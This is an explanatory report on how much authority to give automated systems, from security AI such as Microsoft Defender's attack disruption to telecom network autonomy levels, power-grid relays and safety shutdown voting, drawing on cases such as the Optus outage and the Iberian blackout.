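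If the retailer's managers felt the same way about wrongful actions, they would count D double, and their threshold would rise from 30% to 46%. Even for managers who cared about everyone's losses, the threshold would rise from 10% to 18%.

In one of the stories that Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) gave participants in *Omission and Commission in Judgment and Choice*, a tennis player wants a rival to fall ill before a match and knows what food the rival is allergic to. In one version, the player recommends a dish that contains it. In another, the rival happens to order the dish and the player says nothing. The player's intention and the result are the same, but most participants thought recommending the dish was worse. People who judged inaction less harshly also tended to think it had not caused the harm.

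This result has held up fairly well. Jamison, Yay and Feldman repeated the tennis study in 2020 with 313 people, who rated the harmful action as more immoral by a little under half a standard deviation. A 2022 meta-analysis by Yeung, Yay and Feldman pooled 21 samples and found an average effect of about the same size, with a wide margin of error (0.14 to 0.77 standard deviations). The vaccination result is more disputed. Connolly and Reb argued in 2003 that much of it came from how the question was asked. The meta-analysis also found stronger effects on moral judgement and blame than on people's own decisions, so a manager without this bias may still expect it from whoever reviews the decision afterwards.

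It is unclear how far this applies to trained operators. The participants in these studies were mostly ordinary volunteers with no professional duty to act, and what a job treats as normal seems to matter. A 2007 study by Bar-Eli and colleagues of 286 penalty kicks in professional football found that goalkeepers dived to one side 94% of the time, although staying in the middle would have stopped more shots. Goalkeepers are expected to dive, so they may feel worse about a goal they let in while standing still. Doctors sometimes err towards inaction. Aberegg, Haponik and Terry found in 2005 that lung specialists given hypothetical cases were more likely to choose an inferior option when it meant leaving things as they were. A control-room operator who has to keep a plant running may also prefer to leave things alone, while a security analyst who has to stop intruders may be more inclined to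 act, but none of these studies tested either group.

Some security staff do worry more about inaction once AI is involved. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 practitioners who had used language models in security work. As they handed decisions to the models, their concern shifted from false positives towards missed threats, because they feared relying on the models too much. This concern seems reasonable, given how many real attacks the model dismissed in Canale's simulation. It also suggests that fear of outages is only one reason operators withhold authority from an AI.

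### Who has permission to disconnect something

Security staff who want to disconnect a system often need someone else's permission. Schlette, Empl and colleagues (2024), in *Do You Play It by the Books?*, surveyed 147 security professionals and interviewed nine, most of them at large multinational companies based in Germany. One interviewee said that their legal department approves response plans and actions in advance. Another, from industry or energy, stressed prior authorisation but added that "at times you have to act without [explicit] permission." A third could only advise, because business units or outside contractors ran the systems. An AI working for this third team would also lack the authority to disconnect a system, however accurate it was.

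The same study, which Schlette also included in a 2023 dissertation, examined 1,221 response plans published by vendors and their users, most of them written as code for automation software. On average, software carried out 97% of the steps in a plan without a person. But only 5.5% of all steps were countermeasures, such as blocking an address or quarantining a computer. The rest were mostly for looking up information, moving data, updating tickets or deciding what to do next. Companies adapt these plans before using them, so the figures don't show how often anyone lets the countermeasures run unattended. Still, a security team can automate nearly everything it does while hardly addressing whether software should take disruptive actions.

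Managers sometimes withhold authority to protect themselves. Biege, Brockhoff and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 105 studies of how organisations respond to security incidents. In one, a senior analyst reported that a manager was reluctant to give the team privileged access for fear of liability. SecureWorld's *Who Owns the Cloud Incident at 2 AM?* observes that many engineers can isolate a system but fewer are allowed to, and proposes that companies write down in advance who may take each critical action. The "advance authorization" that CISA calls for would address the same problem.

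The review also contains evidence against the idea that concern for uptime dominates these decisions. Only three of the 105 studies examined how an incident, or the response to it, affects the business. One found that responders typically consider only technical matters and neglect the effect on operations. If that is common, some security teams underestimate D, and the managers who restrict them may be correcting a mistake. But another study in the review found response teams so focused on restoring services that they had little time to analyse what had happened. With so little research, it is hard to say which problem is more common.

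Responders may also fear for their jobs. In Computer Weekly's *Pulling the plug*, Rafal Los of the security company ExtraHop says he would fire a security chief who had to shut down the business because of an attack. He argues that a well-prepared company can cut off a small part of its network instead. This is one person's opinion, and 55% of respondents to the reporter's LinkedIn poll thought pulling the plug was the best way to stop an attack. But a security chief who expects to be judged by someone like Los will hesitate to pull the plug, and even more to let software make that decision.

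A company can be criticised for its defensive measures even when the attack is real. During an attack in 2025, the British retailer Co-op restricted remote access and paused all communication in one zone of its network. The attackers told the BBC that Co-op had "yanked their own plug" and had hurt its own sales and shareholders. Co-op told a parliamentary committee that the measures had kept the criminals out, and that its shops, payments and online business were on separate parts of the network. The attackers had reasons to make the decision look foolish, but Co-op could not prove how much worse the damage would have been without the measures.

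### When a vendor's AI is wrong

If a vendor's AI wrongly shuts down a service, the operator usually has to answer for it first. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), based on interviews with people who govern AI agents in companies, reports that regulators want to hold the company that deploys an agent responsible, rather than the vendor of the underlying model. But interviewees said that overseeing every agent and every decision is difficult in practice. They particularly feared agents that can make irreversible changes to systems, and one insisted that a person must approve any change to machinery settings.

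The operator can try to recover its losses from the vendor, but software contracts often limit the vendor's liability to roughly what the customer has paid. The most prominent dispute of this kind, which involves no AI decision, began after a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and sued for more than $500 million in losses. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped the company's liability at less than $10 million. In 2025 a judge in Georgia let Delta pursue claims that included gross negligence, which such caps often don't cover. An operator whose AI made an ordinary mistake, with no gross negligence by the vendor, would be in a weaker position than Delta.

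People who suffer physical harm have better legal protection. New EU product liability rules treat software, including AI, as a product, and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. Under these rules, a patient injured because a defective AI cut off a medical device could claim compensation from the maker without proving negligence, but a company could not claim for lost orders.

Insurance can make an operator more cautious about disconnecting systems. Cyber insurance often covers income lost in an outage, but typically only after a waiting period of around eight to twelve hours, so it would cover most of a week-long ransomware outage but none of a half-hour wrongful isolation. If insurance paid $100,000 of the retailer's $140,000 loss from a missed threat and nothing for a wrongful isolation, the retailer's threshold would rise from 30% to 60%. An insurer could counter this by charging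 less to companies that contain attacks quickly. Some policies pay for a voluntary shutdown that limits an attack, but an operator would need to check whether that includes a shutdown over a false alarm.

Insurers are also becoming warier of AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. An operator that gives a language-model agent the power to disconnect systems should therefore check whether its policies cover the agent's mistakes in the same way as any other software failure.

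## Company and telecom networks

Most companies that use AI for security still require a person's approval before it acts. *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) is a survey by Darktrace, a security company whose products can respond to attacks by themselves. It covers more than 1,500 executives, managers and practitioners, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Darktrace asked them how much autonomy AI has in their security operations centre, the team that detects and responds to attacks.

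| | AI can act independently | AI can act with human approval | AI only recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 14% | 70% | 13% |
| Security chiefs | 18% | 75% | 5% |
| IT managers | 15% | 71% | 12% |
| Security architects | 9% | 61% | 25% |
| Threat analysts | 9% | 58% | 27% |

Security chiefs were twice as likely as threat analysts to say that AI acts independently, and analysts were about five times as likely to say that it only gives advice. Darktrace suspects that executives overestimate how advanced their companies' technology is. That is plausible, since analysts work with the tools every day. But the analysts and executives may also work for different kinds of company, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

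Darktrace also reports that 74% of respondents are limiting AI's autonomy until its explanations improve. This is a little odd, because 89% said they already have good visibility into the AI's reasoning. Perhaps an explanation can be good enough for reading an alert but not for letting software disconnect a machine. The survey statement also combines a practice with a reason for it, so someone who limits autonomy because of outages might well agree just because they do limit it.

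A second survey, of 500 security chiefs, found more automation. Wakefield Research conducted it in June 2026 for Kai, another security company. SecurityInfoWatch reports that 32% of their organisations permit automated remediation, in which software fixes problems as well as finding them. THE Journal's *AI Attacks Push Organizations Toward Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* adds that this happens without human approval. The most common obstacle to further automation was lack of trust in automated decisions, which 52% named. Governance and compliance came next at 43%, and only 21% named budgets.

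Part of the gap between 14% and 32% comes from who answered the surveys. Kai surveyed only security chiefs, all at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Among the security chiefs in Darktrace's survey, 18% reported independent action, which still leaves 14 percentage points unexplained.

The type of action probably explains much of the rest. Kai asked about vulnerability management, the work of finding and fixing weaknesses before an attacker uses them. Staff can test a fix and schedule it for a quiet hour, whereas containment interrupts a machine at whatever moment the alarm goes off. Darktrace also asked for one level of autonomy for the whole security operation, while Kai's figures seem to come from a list of activities that a company might automate. A company that installs routine fixes automatically but requires approval to isolate a server could answer both surveys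 truthfully and be counted in both Kai's 32% and Darktrace's 70%.

Both sponsors sell automation, so they benefit if customers conclude that human response is too slow. Many teams may also be at an earlier stage than either survey suggests. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026) reports that 79% of security operations centres use AI tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. The others presumably let analysts use AI as they choose and have not yet had to decide what it may disconnect.

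### Is the reluctance about outages?

Neither Darktrace's nor Kai's published results separate fear of outages from other reasons for distrusting AI. A security chief who doubts automated decisions might worry that one will stop the order server, but might equally worry about a missed attack or a failed audit.

Strike48's *Agentic Security Survey* (2026) comes closer. The company, which also sells AI agents for security, surveyed 100 security leaders and found that 71% worry that an agent might do something unintended or harmful. That could include causing a needless outage, but also deleting evidence or leaking data. Almost as many (69%) worry about wrong answers, and 57% worry about agents acting on incomplete or incorrect data. While 84% agree that agents should do the first, most routine level of security work, only 22% are ready to automate it fully.

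*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), which predates the current AI boom, says that most security teams want to avoid any automated decision that could disrupt the business, because false positives have destroyed trust in detection tools. This claim comes from the paper's introduction, not from its interviews with 21 practitioners.

In 2013 attackers installed malicious software on the network of the American retailer Target to steal customers' card details. A new detection tool, part of a $1.6 million purchase, raised an alarm. Staff in Bangalore passed it on to Minneapolis, where nobody acted. The tool could have deleted the malicious file automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that function off. The theft, one of the best known in retail history, went ahead even though the tool had detected the file and a reviewer could have approved its deletion.

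The interviews in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* show that practitioners disagree about how much harm a mistaken action does. One analyst considered automated responses too risky. Another thought delay was the greater danger: "If an account is accidentally locked, it's not a big deal." An administrator could unlock the account the next day. Both views can be right, because a trainee who is locked out loses an afternoon of work, while locking the account that runs the payroll software could disrupt payroll.

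Some interviewees warned that a language model's errors could interrupt legitimate work, harm a company's reputation and drive customers away. One manager described a model that kept flagging the company's nightly backups as data theft. Large encrypted transfers at night look like theft to anyone who doesn't know the backup schedule. If the model had been allowed to act, it could have stopped the backups, which a company needs to recover from ransomware.

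However, security chiefs in the same study described automation as essential because there are so many alerts. One, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, had already deployed a language model to automate parts of the response, such as assessing alerts about an account that logs in from two distant places within an impossibly short time.

Cost and the engineering work needed to build and maintain automation are also obstacles, and were the biggest barriers in a 2024 survey by SANS, a security training organisation. Fear of outages is clearly one reason operators withhold authority from AI, but nobody seems to have measured how much of their reluctance it explains.

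### How one product decides to disconnect a machine

Microsoft designed attack disruption, the part of Defender that isolated QNET's computer, with this fear in mind. In TechRepublic's *Microsoft Defender 365* (2023), Microsoft's Raviv Tamir said that stopping ransomware would win applause, but that if the software isolated machines by mistake, "then I've just disrupted operations significantly." Microsoft then excluded key systems from attack disruption and used it only against human-operated ransomware and fraud through hijacked email accounts.

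Microsoft's software starts by combining related signals from computers, user accounts, email and cloud applications into a single incident, because one signal is rarely enough to identify an attack. A login from an unusual place might come from an employee on holiday, and a strange command might come from an administrator at work, but the two together, followed by a burst of file changes, look like an attack. The software then identifies which machines and accounts the attacker controls.

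It then chooses an action to suit the incident. At QNET there was no sign that the attacker had moved beyond one computer, but malicious code was already running on it, so blocking the user's account wouldn't have been enough. The software isolated the computer, leaving only its connection to Defender. If the suspect device doesn't run Microsoft's software, Defender can make the machines around it block its traffic. Tamir calls this "reverse isolation." It is useful for personal laptops and other equipment the security team doesn't manage.

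Microsoft requires a confidence level of at least 99% for containment, meaning that at least 99% of a detector's hits must be correct. It measures this precision on data from real customers. To judge whether a hit was correct, it combines the outputs of machine-learning models, evidence from its various products and classification by its own experts. New detectors start in audit mode, where they only monitor, and Microsoft releases them gradually if they are accurate enough.

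So the 99% is Microsoft's assessment of its own work, and the models that help to grade a hit may share blind spots with the ones that produced it. Microsoft doesn't say how many hits the figure is based on. How it counts what Alahmadi and colleagues call benign triggers is also unclear. These are alarms that correctly match a suspicious pattern but have a legitimate explanation, and their interviewees attributed most false positives to them. Acting on a benign trigger can still take an administrator's machine offline in the middle of authorised work.

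Taken at face value, 99% is a demanding standard. By the formula for the action threshold, it is the break-even point only if a wrongful action does 99 times as much harm as a missed threat. For an office workstation, the missed threat would usually do more harm. Microsoft may set the standard this high because it uses a single standard for all its customers, including those whose workstations run something vital, or because it expects more blame for a wrongful isolation than for a missed attack.

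The standard may also be less strict than it sounds, because it is an average. If nine in ten containment actions are right 99.9% of the time, the remaining tenth could be right 91% of the time and the average would still be 99%. An operator deciding whether to let Defender act in doubtful cases needs to know its accuracy in those cases. Precision also excludes missed threats. A detector that acted only on the most blatant attacks could reach 99% while letting most intruders through. Microsoft publishes no matching figure for the attacks Defender does not act on.

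Accuracy can be lower when software only raises alerts. Another Microsoft tool, the Dynamic Threat Detection Agent, uses a language model to look for attacks that other detectors missed. According to Security Point Break (2026), 80.1% of 1,088 graded alerts from 208 organisations were correct, but the share fell to 72.9% for alerts about an attacker first getting in. This is a problem for automatic containment, because disconnecting a machine prevents the most damage at the start of an attack. At 80% precision, acting would still do less harm on average than doing nothing if a missed threat did more than a quarter as much harm as a wrongful action, but asking an analyst may be better than either.

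Customers can restrict what Defender does. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* explains how to exempt particular user accounts, network addresses and groups of devices, and warns that each exemption weakens protection. A hospital could exempt the computers in its operating theatres, for example, but Defender would then not automatically contain an attacker there. Microsoft also lets customers take the narrower step of naming programs or connections that keep working when a device is isolated, so an essential function can continue while everything else is cut off.

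Defender's settings for device groups range from "full" automation through several "semi" levels, which require approval for some or all repairs, to no automated response. According to Microsoft's 2024 setup instructions, attack disruption cuts off machines without approval even at the "semi" levels, which an administrator might reasonably not expect. Only "no automated response" exempts a group from containment, and it also switches off automatic investigation. To leave attack disruption entirely, a customer has to open a support case and explain why. The product therefore acts autonomously unless a customer opts out. This casts doubt on Darktrace's 14%, because some of the people who said their AI needs approval may be running software that acts without it.

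After Defender acts, the incident page shows a yellow banner, the affected machines and accounts, and the reason for the action. Staff can release a device or re-enable an account from the same page. Microsoft advises them to finish investigating first, since an early release could let the attacker back in. A separate column shows whether each restriction is still in force. In a large company, staff couldn't tell from a list of past actions that someone's laptop was still offline.

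### Levels of autonomy in telecom networks

Telecom operators have a formal scale for network autonomy. TM Forum, an industry association, defines six levels, from 0 for manual operation to 5 for full autonomy. iTecSpec's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels* reproduces a similar scale from the mobile industry's technical standards. This scale divides the work into five tasks and assigns each to people, software or both.

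| Level | Carrying out actions | Monitoring | Finding causes | Deciding what to do | Setting goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | People | People | People | People | People |
| 1 | Both | Both | People | People | People |
| 2 | Software | Both | Both | People | People |
| 3 | Software | Software | Both | Both | People |
| 4 | Software | Software | Software | Software | Both |
| 5 | Software | Software | Software | Software | Software |

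The step from Level 3 to Level 4 matters most here. At Level 3, people still share in decisions, for instance by approving what the software proposes. At Level 4, the software decides and acts within goals and limits that people can set beforehand. At Level 5, even supervision is optional, according to iTecSpec's *Generic autonomous network level*.

Operators who announce Level 4 rarely mean their whole network. According to Telecoms Tech News (2026), TM Forum awards the level to one job in one part of a network, such as handling faults in the radio equipment. By June 2026 it had validated 40 such cases at 17 operators. One is at NBN Co, which runs Australia's national broadband network, where certain weather makes the atmosphere bend radio signals and degrades wireless broadband. An AI agent predicts the problem, finds the cause and applies a fix, which it can reverse automatically. It works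 without human intervention "in the standard operational flow," so people remain responsible for whatever falls outside it.

Estimates for whole companies are much lower, and they vary. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* reports TM Forum's view that most operators are between Levels 2 and 3. In its survey of 125 people at 80 companies, 21% put their company at Level 3 or above, up from 19% a year earlier. Accenture, however, found 79% of operators at Level 0 or 1. In an IBM survey, 6% of operators reported Level 4.

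Some of the disagreement comes from how automation is measured. TM Forum itself has found its assessment tool too subjective. Operators also have reasons to exaggerate. In Fierce Network's *How automated are operator networks today* (2026), an executive at the automation vendor Blue Planet says that one extremely large North American carrier privately admits it is between Levels 1 and 2, while operators publicly claim to be between 3 and 4. Blue Planet has an interest in saying this because it sells automation to operators, but Accenture's figures are consistent with its claim.

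On any of these estimates, people still make or share most decisions about telecom networks. Their control is clearest in unusual cases. Telecoms Tech News cites research by the firm TeckNexus on 50 operators, none of which had removed human review of exceptions. Operators give software more freedom over small adjustments. During a severe winter storm in January 2026, T-Mobile's network made around 30,000 changes to its antennas to keep customers connected. A badly adjusted antenna gives some people a worse signal, which the next adjustment can correct, but wrongly withdrawing a major route could cut off a city.

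Fear of outages doesn't stand out among the obstacles operators report. In TM Forum's *How telcos worldwide are implementing AN*, 61% of respondents called data quality very challenging and 60% said the same of automating across different parts of the network, largely because of old systems. More than half named budgets or competing priorities. TM Forum says that full automation requires "a willingness to hand real-time control to automated systems," but doesn't report how many operators lack it.

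Uptime requirements can also be a reason to automate. TM Forum says that human error during network changes causes the overwhelming majority of outages, though it gives no data. China Mobile reports that automation has cut its average repair time by 30%. An operator with a strict availability target might therefore trust software over a tired engineer to make a routine change.

This argument is stronger for older automation than for language-model agents. Gabriele Di Piazza of Blue Planet says operators could validate earlier machine-learning systems over time, but with agents "you need to restart the level of trust," because agents can invent facts and compound their own errors. Pearce (2026) adds in *Autonomous networks are one thing* that operators are pushing ahead with agents while the most advanced models expose new security risks.

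### The Optus outage

An outage at Optus, Australia's second-largest telecom company, probably best illustrates what operators fear, though it involved no AI. At about 4:05 a.m. on 8 November 2023, roughly 90 Optus routers automatically disconnected from the network. More than 10 million people and 400,000 businesses lost phone or internet service, some for up to about 14 hours. Hospitals lost phone lines, shops couldn't take card payments, and Melbourne's trains were disrupted.

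The routers were following a fixed rule to cut a connection when they received too many entries over it. Routers exchange lists of network addresses and the paths to them, and too many entries can make a router run out of memory and fail, so manufacturers set a limit. According to Optus's submission to an Australian Senate inquiry, the trouble began after a software upgrade at a North American internet exchange owned by its parent company, Singtel. Optus's network then received changed routes from another Singtel router. The changes spread through the network and exceeded the limit on router after router. Optus said that the limits were default settings from the manufacturer, Cisco.

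Each router followed its settings, and the rule is sensible for a single router. The damage came from about 90 routers isolating themselves together. Spare capacity can make up for one wrongly isolated router, but not for all of them. The harm from a mistaken action therefore depends on how many others happen at the same time, and routers with identical rules and identical information will all act at once.

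That lesson applies fairly directly to AI. A company that runs the same detector on every machine can't treat the detector's mistakes as independent. If the detector mistakes an ordinary software update for ransomware on one laptop, it will probably do the same on thousands. A precision of 99% is little reassurance if the false 1% of detections all happen in one morning. The cause would also be harder to find than a fixed limit in a router's settings.

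Optus took hours to find the cause, even though the rule was readable. Its engineers suspected their own maintenance work from the night before and reversed it, which didn't help. They also had to consider whether someone was attacking the network. Optus eventually had about 150 engineers and technicians on the problem. Once they understood it, they still had to send people to sites around the country to reconnect or restart some routers by hand. They then let traffic back gradually to avoid overloading the network again. Lambo Kanagaratnam, who ran Optus's networks, told the Senate inquiry that the company had no plan for an outage on that scale because it had so much spare equipment that it didn't expect one.

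Fourteen hours is about sixteen years' worth of the downtime that 99.99% availability allows. The most serious harm was to people who needed help. The Australian Communications and Media Authority, which regulates telecom companies, found that 2,145 people couldn't reach the emergency number during the outage. Optus also failed to check afterwards on the welfare of 369 people who had tried to call. Its chief executive, Kelly Bayer Rosmarin, resigned less than two weeks after the outage, and the company paid more than A$12 million in penalties in 2024.

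Those calls should have gone through, because a mobile phone that can't find its own network can use a competitor's for an emergency call. But some of Optus's towers kept broadcasting after the routers had shut themselves off and the towers had lost their link to the rest of the network, so phones stayed connected to towers that couldn't carry a call. Richard Bean, who reviewed the outage for the Australian government, recommended that operators make sure towers stop broadcasting in that situation.

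## Automatic trips that operators already accept

Grid operators let machines disconnect power lines even though they are required to keep power available. A protective relay measures the electricity in a line, transformer or generator and signals a circuit breaker to open if the measurements indicate a fault. This is called a trip. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) counts 19,370 operations of such protection systems in North America in 2024, or about 53 a day. These operations were autonomous because nobody approved them beforehand, but they involved no AI, since relays follow fixed rules.

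### How a relay decides

The simplest relays trip when the current exceeds a limit. Long power lines usually have distance relays, which divide voltage by current to calculate the distance to a fault.

Suppose a 230,000-volt line has an impedance (its opposition to alternating current) of 50 ohms. In normal use, the relay at one end might measure 133,000 volts between one wire and the ground, and a current of 500 amperes. Dividing the voltage by the current gives 266 ohms. If a tree then falls on the line, the current might jump to 4,000 amperes and the voltage might drop to 100,000, which gives 25 ohms. That is half the line's impedance, so the tree is about halfway along the line.

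Engineers typically set the relay to trip at once if the result is below about 80% of the line's impedance, or 40 ohms here. The margin keeps small measurement errors from tripping the line for a fault on the next one. Another setting, perhaps 60 ohms, covers the far end of the line and a little beyond it. The relay waits about a third of a second before it trips on that setting, to give the next line's relay time to act first.

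A modern relay detects a fault in about one cycle of the alternating current, or a sixtieth of a second in North America. The breaker takes a few more cycles to open, so the line is usually dead within a tenth of a second. A person needs about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, and much longer to interpret a set of readings. During that time, eight times the normal current heats the wires 64 times as fast. Nearby generators also speed up because the fault keeps them from delivering their power, and within a few tenths of a second they can fall out of step with the rest of the grid. The damage during the delay, l(t) in the earlier formula, is then almost as large as L, so waiting for a person would be about as harmful as ignoring the fault.

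A fast relay can still be wrong. On 14 August 2003, the ratio of voltage to current on a heavily loaded line in Ohio fell below a relay's setting. The relay tripped the line, although it had no fault, and the failure spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power. NERC's standards now generally forbid settings that would trip a line at up to 150% of its rated load. Engineers could prevent a repeat by changing a number in the relay's settings, but they can rarely fix a learned detector that way.

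### Dependability and security

Relay engineers use "dependability" to mean that a relay trips when it should, and "security" to mean that it does not trip when it should not. (This kind of security has nothing to do with attackers.) A more sensitive setting usually improves dependability but reduces security.

Engineers have traditionally favoured dependability. They often install two relays on an important line and let either one trip it, with relays elsewhere as a backup. The *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026) from WECC, which oversees reliability on the western North American grid, explains that a failure to trip is worse than a needless trip because the fault stays on the system for longer and more distant relays have to clear it, which usually disconnects more equipment.

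A needless trip often leaves no customers without power, because planners design the grid to withstand the loss of any one line. If a needless trip costs $10,000 in staff time, and a fault left in place would destroy $1 million of equipment, tripping the line is worthwhile when the probability of a real fault is above about 1%.

On a hot afternoon, when neighbouring lines are already full, a needless trip could overload them and black out a city. If that raised the average cost of a needless trip to $4 million, the threshold would be 80%. In practice the threshold would rise by less, because a fault that stays in place can also black out a stressed grid.

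Bernabeu, Thorp and Centeno proposed in 2012 that the balance should change with these conditions. In their scheme, three relays protect a line. Any one of them can normally trip it, but when the grid is under stress, it takes two. A decision tree, a simple kind of learned program, uses measurements from across the grid to choose between the two modes. It can't trip anything itself, so this seems a sensible way to use a learned system that operators don't fully trust. Choosing the wrong mode when the grid is under stress could still contribute to a blackout.

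### How often relays get it wrong

NERC calls it a misoperation when a relay acts when it shouldn't, misses a threat or trips too late. The *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) from ReliabilityFirst, one of NERC's regional bodies, defines the misoperation rate as misoperations divided by total operations. North America had 1,085 misoperations in 2024, a rate of 5.6%, down from 6.4% in 2020. The rate on the western grid was 4.3% in the last quarter of 2025, according to WECC. Only six of the 53 misoperations there that quarter were failures to trip, or slow trips, during a fault.

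If most misoperations are needless trips, roughly one trip in twenty is wrong. Relays would then be about 95% precise, well below the 99% that Microsoft requires before Defender contains a machine. Grid operators accept the lower figure because a missed fault can be very destructive, while spare lines limit the harm from most mistakes. Mistakes are also rare for any one piece of equipment. NERC counts about 36,000 high-voltage circuits and transformers, and there was roughly one misoperation for every 33 of them in 2024.

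Relays also have an easier detection problem than security software. Lightning and trees cause thousands of real faults a year, and a fault usually looks nothing like normal operation, whereas an intruder with a stolen password can look much like an employee.

In the northeastern region, the misoperation rate rose to about 12% in 2024, partly because there were fewer total operations. About half of the region's misoperations happen when there is no fault, so a year with fewer storms can raise the rate even if the relays work just as well as before. Flooding, repeated misoperations of the same equipment and a change in how one company reports misoperations also contributed.

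NERC attributes 43% of the misoperations in 2024 to human performance. That share is made up of incorrect settings (26% of all misoperations), equipment left in the wrong state after someone worked on it (9%), and design and logic errors (8%). The causes vary by region. WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025) attributes 41% of cases in the west to incorrect settings, while ReliabilityFirst found that equipment failure caused slightly more misoperations in its region than human error did.

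Misoperations do the most harm when something else has already gone wrong. They occurred in 34 of the 60 transmission disturbances that NERC analysed for 2024. A wrongful trip can turn a minor fault into a disturbance large enough to report, so relays didn't necessarily start most of these disturbances.

### Shutdown systems and voting

Refineries, chemical plants and nuclear power stations also rely on automatic shutdowns. In a typical system, a sensor measures a quantity such as the pressure in a vessel, a logic unit compares the reading with a limit, and a valve cuts off the supply if the reading passes the limit. Engineers keep the system separate from the plant's ordinary controls so that one failure is less likely to disable both.

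A shutdown system may sit idle for years, and a broken one looks the same as a working one until someone tests it. If hidden failures occur at a rate of λ a year and staff test the system every T years, the system is out of order about λT/2 of the time. With a failure rate of 2% a year and annual tests, it would miss about 1% of real emergencies. Testing every six months would reduce that to about 0.5%.

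Engineers can do much better by combining several channels, each with its own sensor. Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of missing a real emergency and a 1% chance of a false trip in a given year, and the channels fail independently.

| Arrangement | Missed emergency | False trip |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two channels can trip | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Both of two channels must agree | 1.99% | 0.01% |
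| Two of three channels must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

If each channel independently has a 1% chance of missing an emergency and a 1% chance of tripping falsely, the chance of each mistake in the whole system depends on how the channels are combined. When either of two channels can shut down the plant, the chance of missing an emergency is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, but the chance of a false trip is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. When both must agree, the chance of a miss is about 2% and the chance of a false trip is 0.01%. When two of three must agree, each kind of mistake has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. This is far lower than with a single channel, but it adds the cost of two more channels.

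The best arrangement depends on how much a missed emergency costs compared with a false trip. Suppose the plant has a real emergency once in ten years. Letting either of two channels trip the plant is better than requiring both to agree if a missed emergency costs more than ten times as much as a false trip. Leaving aside the price of the third channel, the either-channel arrangement is better than two-of-three only if a missed emergency costs more than about 990 times as much. An explosion might well cost that much more than a few hours of lost production, but where false trips are also expensive, two-of-three is usually the best choice.

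These figures depend heavily on the channels failing independently. A technician can enter the same wrong limit in all three channels, or a flood can disable them together. Suppose that one tenth of each channel's missed emergencies come from a cause that affects all three. That cause alone makes the two-of-three system miss 0.1% of emergencies, and its total rises to about 0.12%, four times the figure in the table. Adding more channels of the same kind would barely help, because the shared cause would affect them too.

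Three copies of one AI model are an extreme case because they have the same training and therefore largely the same blind spots. If one copy mistakes a company's nightly backup for data theft, the others probably will too. If a single copy had a 1% chance of each mistake and the copies shared every error, a two-of-three vote would also have a 1% chance of each mistake. Language models' answers vary at random, so a vote can remove some occasional slips, but not a mistake that the model makes consistently.

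Different models may not fail independently either. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested 27 programs that students had written separately to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In 2025, Kim, Garg and colleagues found that when two language models were both wrong on one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. *SecODD*'s requirement for two independent signs of ransomware therefore looks more useful than asking two models about one sign. For example, an operator could require both unusual file changes and a connection to a known attacker's server before software isolates a machine.

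### The Iberian blackout

Even a relay that protects its own equipment correctly can harm the grid. At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the power systems of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost electricity, for up to 16 hours in parts of Spain, according to POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. In its final report, published in March 2026, an expert panel of European grid operators and regulators found no single cause, but automatic disconnections spread the failure.

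The problem was high voltage. In an alternating-current grid, some power, called reactive power, flows back and forth without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs it holds the voltage down. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so when one disconnected, it stopped absorbing and the voltage rose elsewhere, which tripped other plants.

| Time | Event |
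|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large wind and solar plants cut their output by about 500 MW, and another 208 MW of smaller ones ramp down or disconnect |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, which cuts off 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnects in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
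| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects, and the system collapses |

The Granada transformer connected several renewable plants to the main grid. Enlit reports that the transformer's protection responded to high voltage on the plants' side. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* gives the grid-side voltage as 417.9 kilovolts, which is below the usual European limit of 420. The relay had no information about how losing 355 MW would affect the rest of Spain.

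Some plants clearly should not have tripped. The panel found that some had voltage limits set lower than the rules required, and others tripped instantly when a short delay would have let a brief spike pass. But even correct settings would have left little room for error. Spain allowed its main grid to reach 435 kilovolts, and some generators had to stay connected only up to that level, so a plant could follow every rule and still disconnect when the grid most needed it.

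Slow human action contributed too. The machines that made matters worse acted automatically, but operators switched Spain's shunt reactors by hand. These are large coils that absorb reactive power, which lowers the voltage, so connecting more of them could have helped. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing by the association of European grid operators, says that about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had disconnected some reactors earlier, when the voltage was low, and did not have time to reconnect them.

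The grid's automatic defences worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. They disconnect customers when generation runs short, but the main threat here was high voltage. Disconnecting customers can raise voltage further, because some of their equipment absorbs reactive power.

In response to Europe's worst blackout in twenty years, the panel recommended checking protection settings, investigating unexpected generator trips even when they cause no wider trouble, and adding automatic switching for the reactors. None of the recommendations that POWER Magazine lists would require a human to approve a trip.

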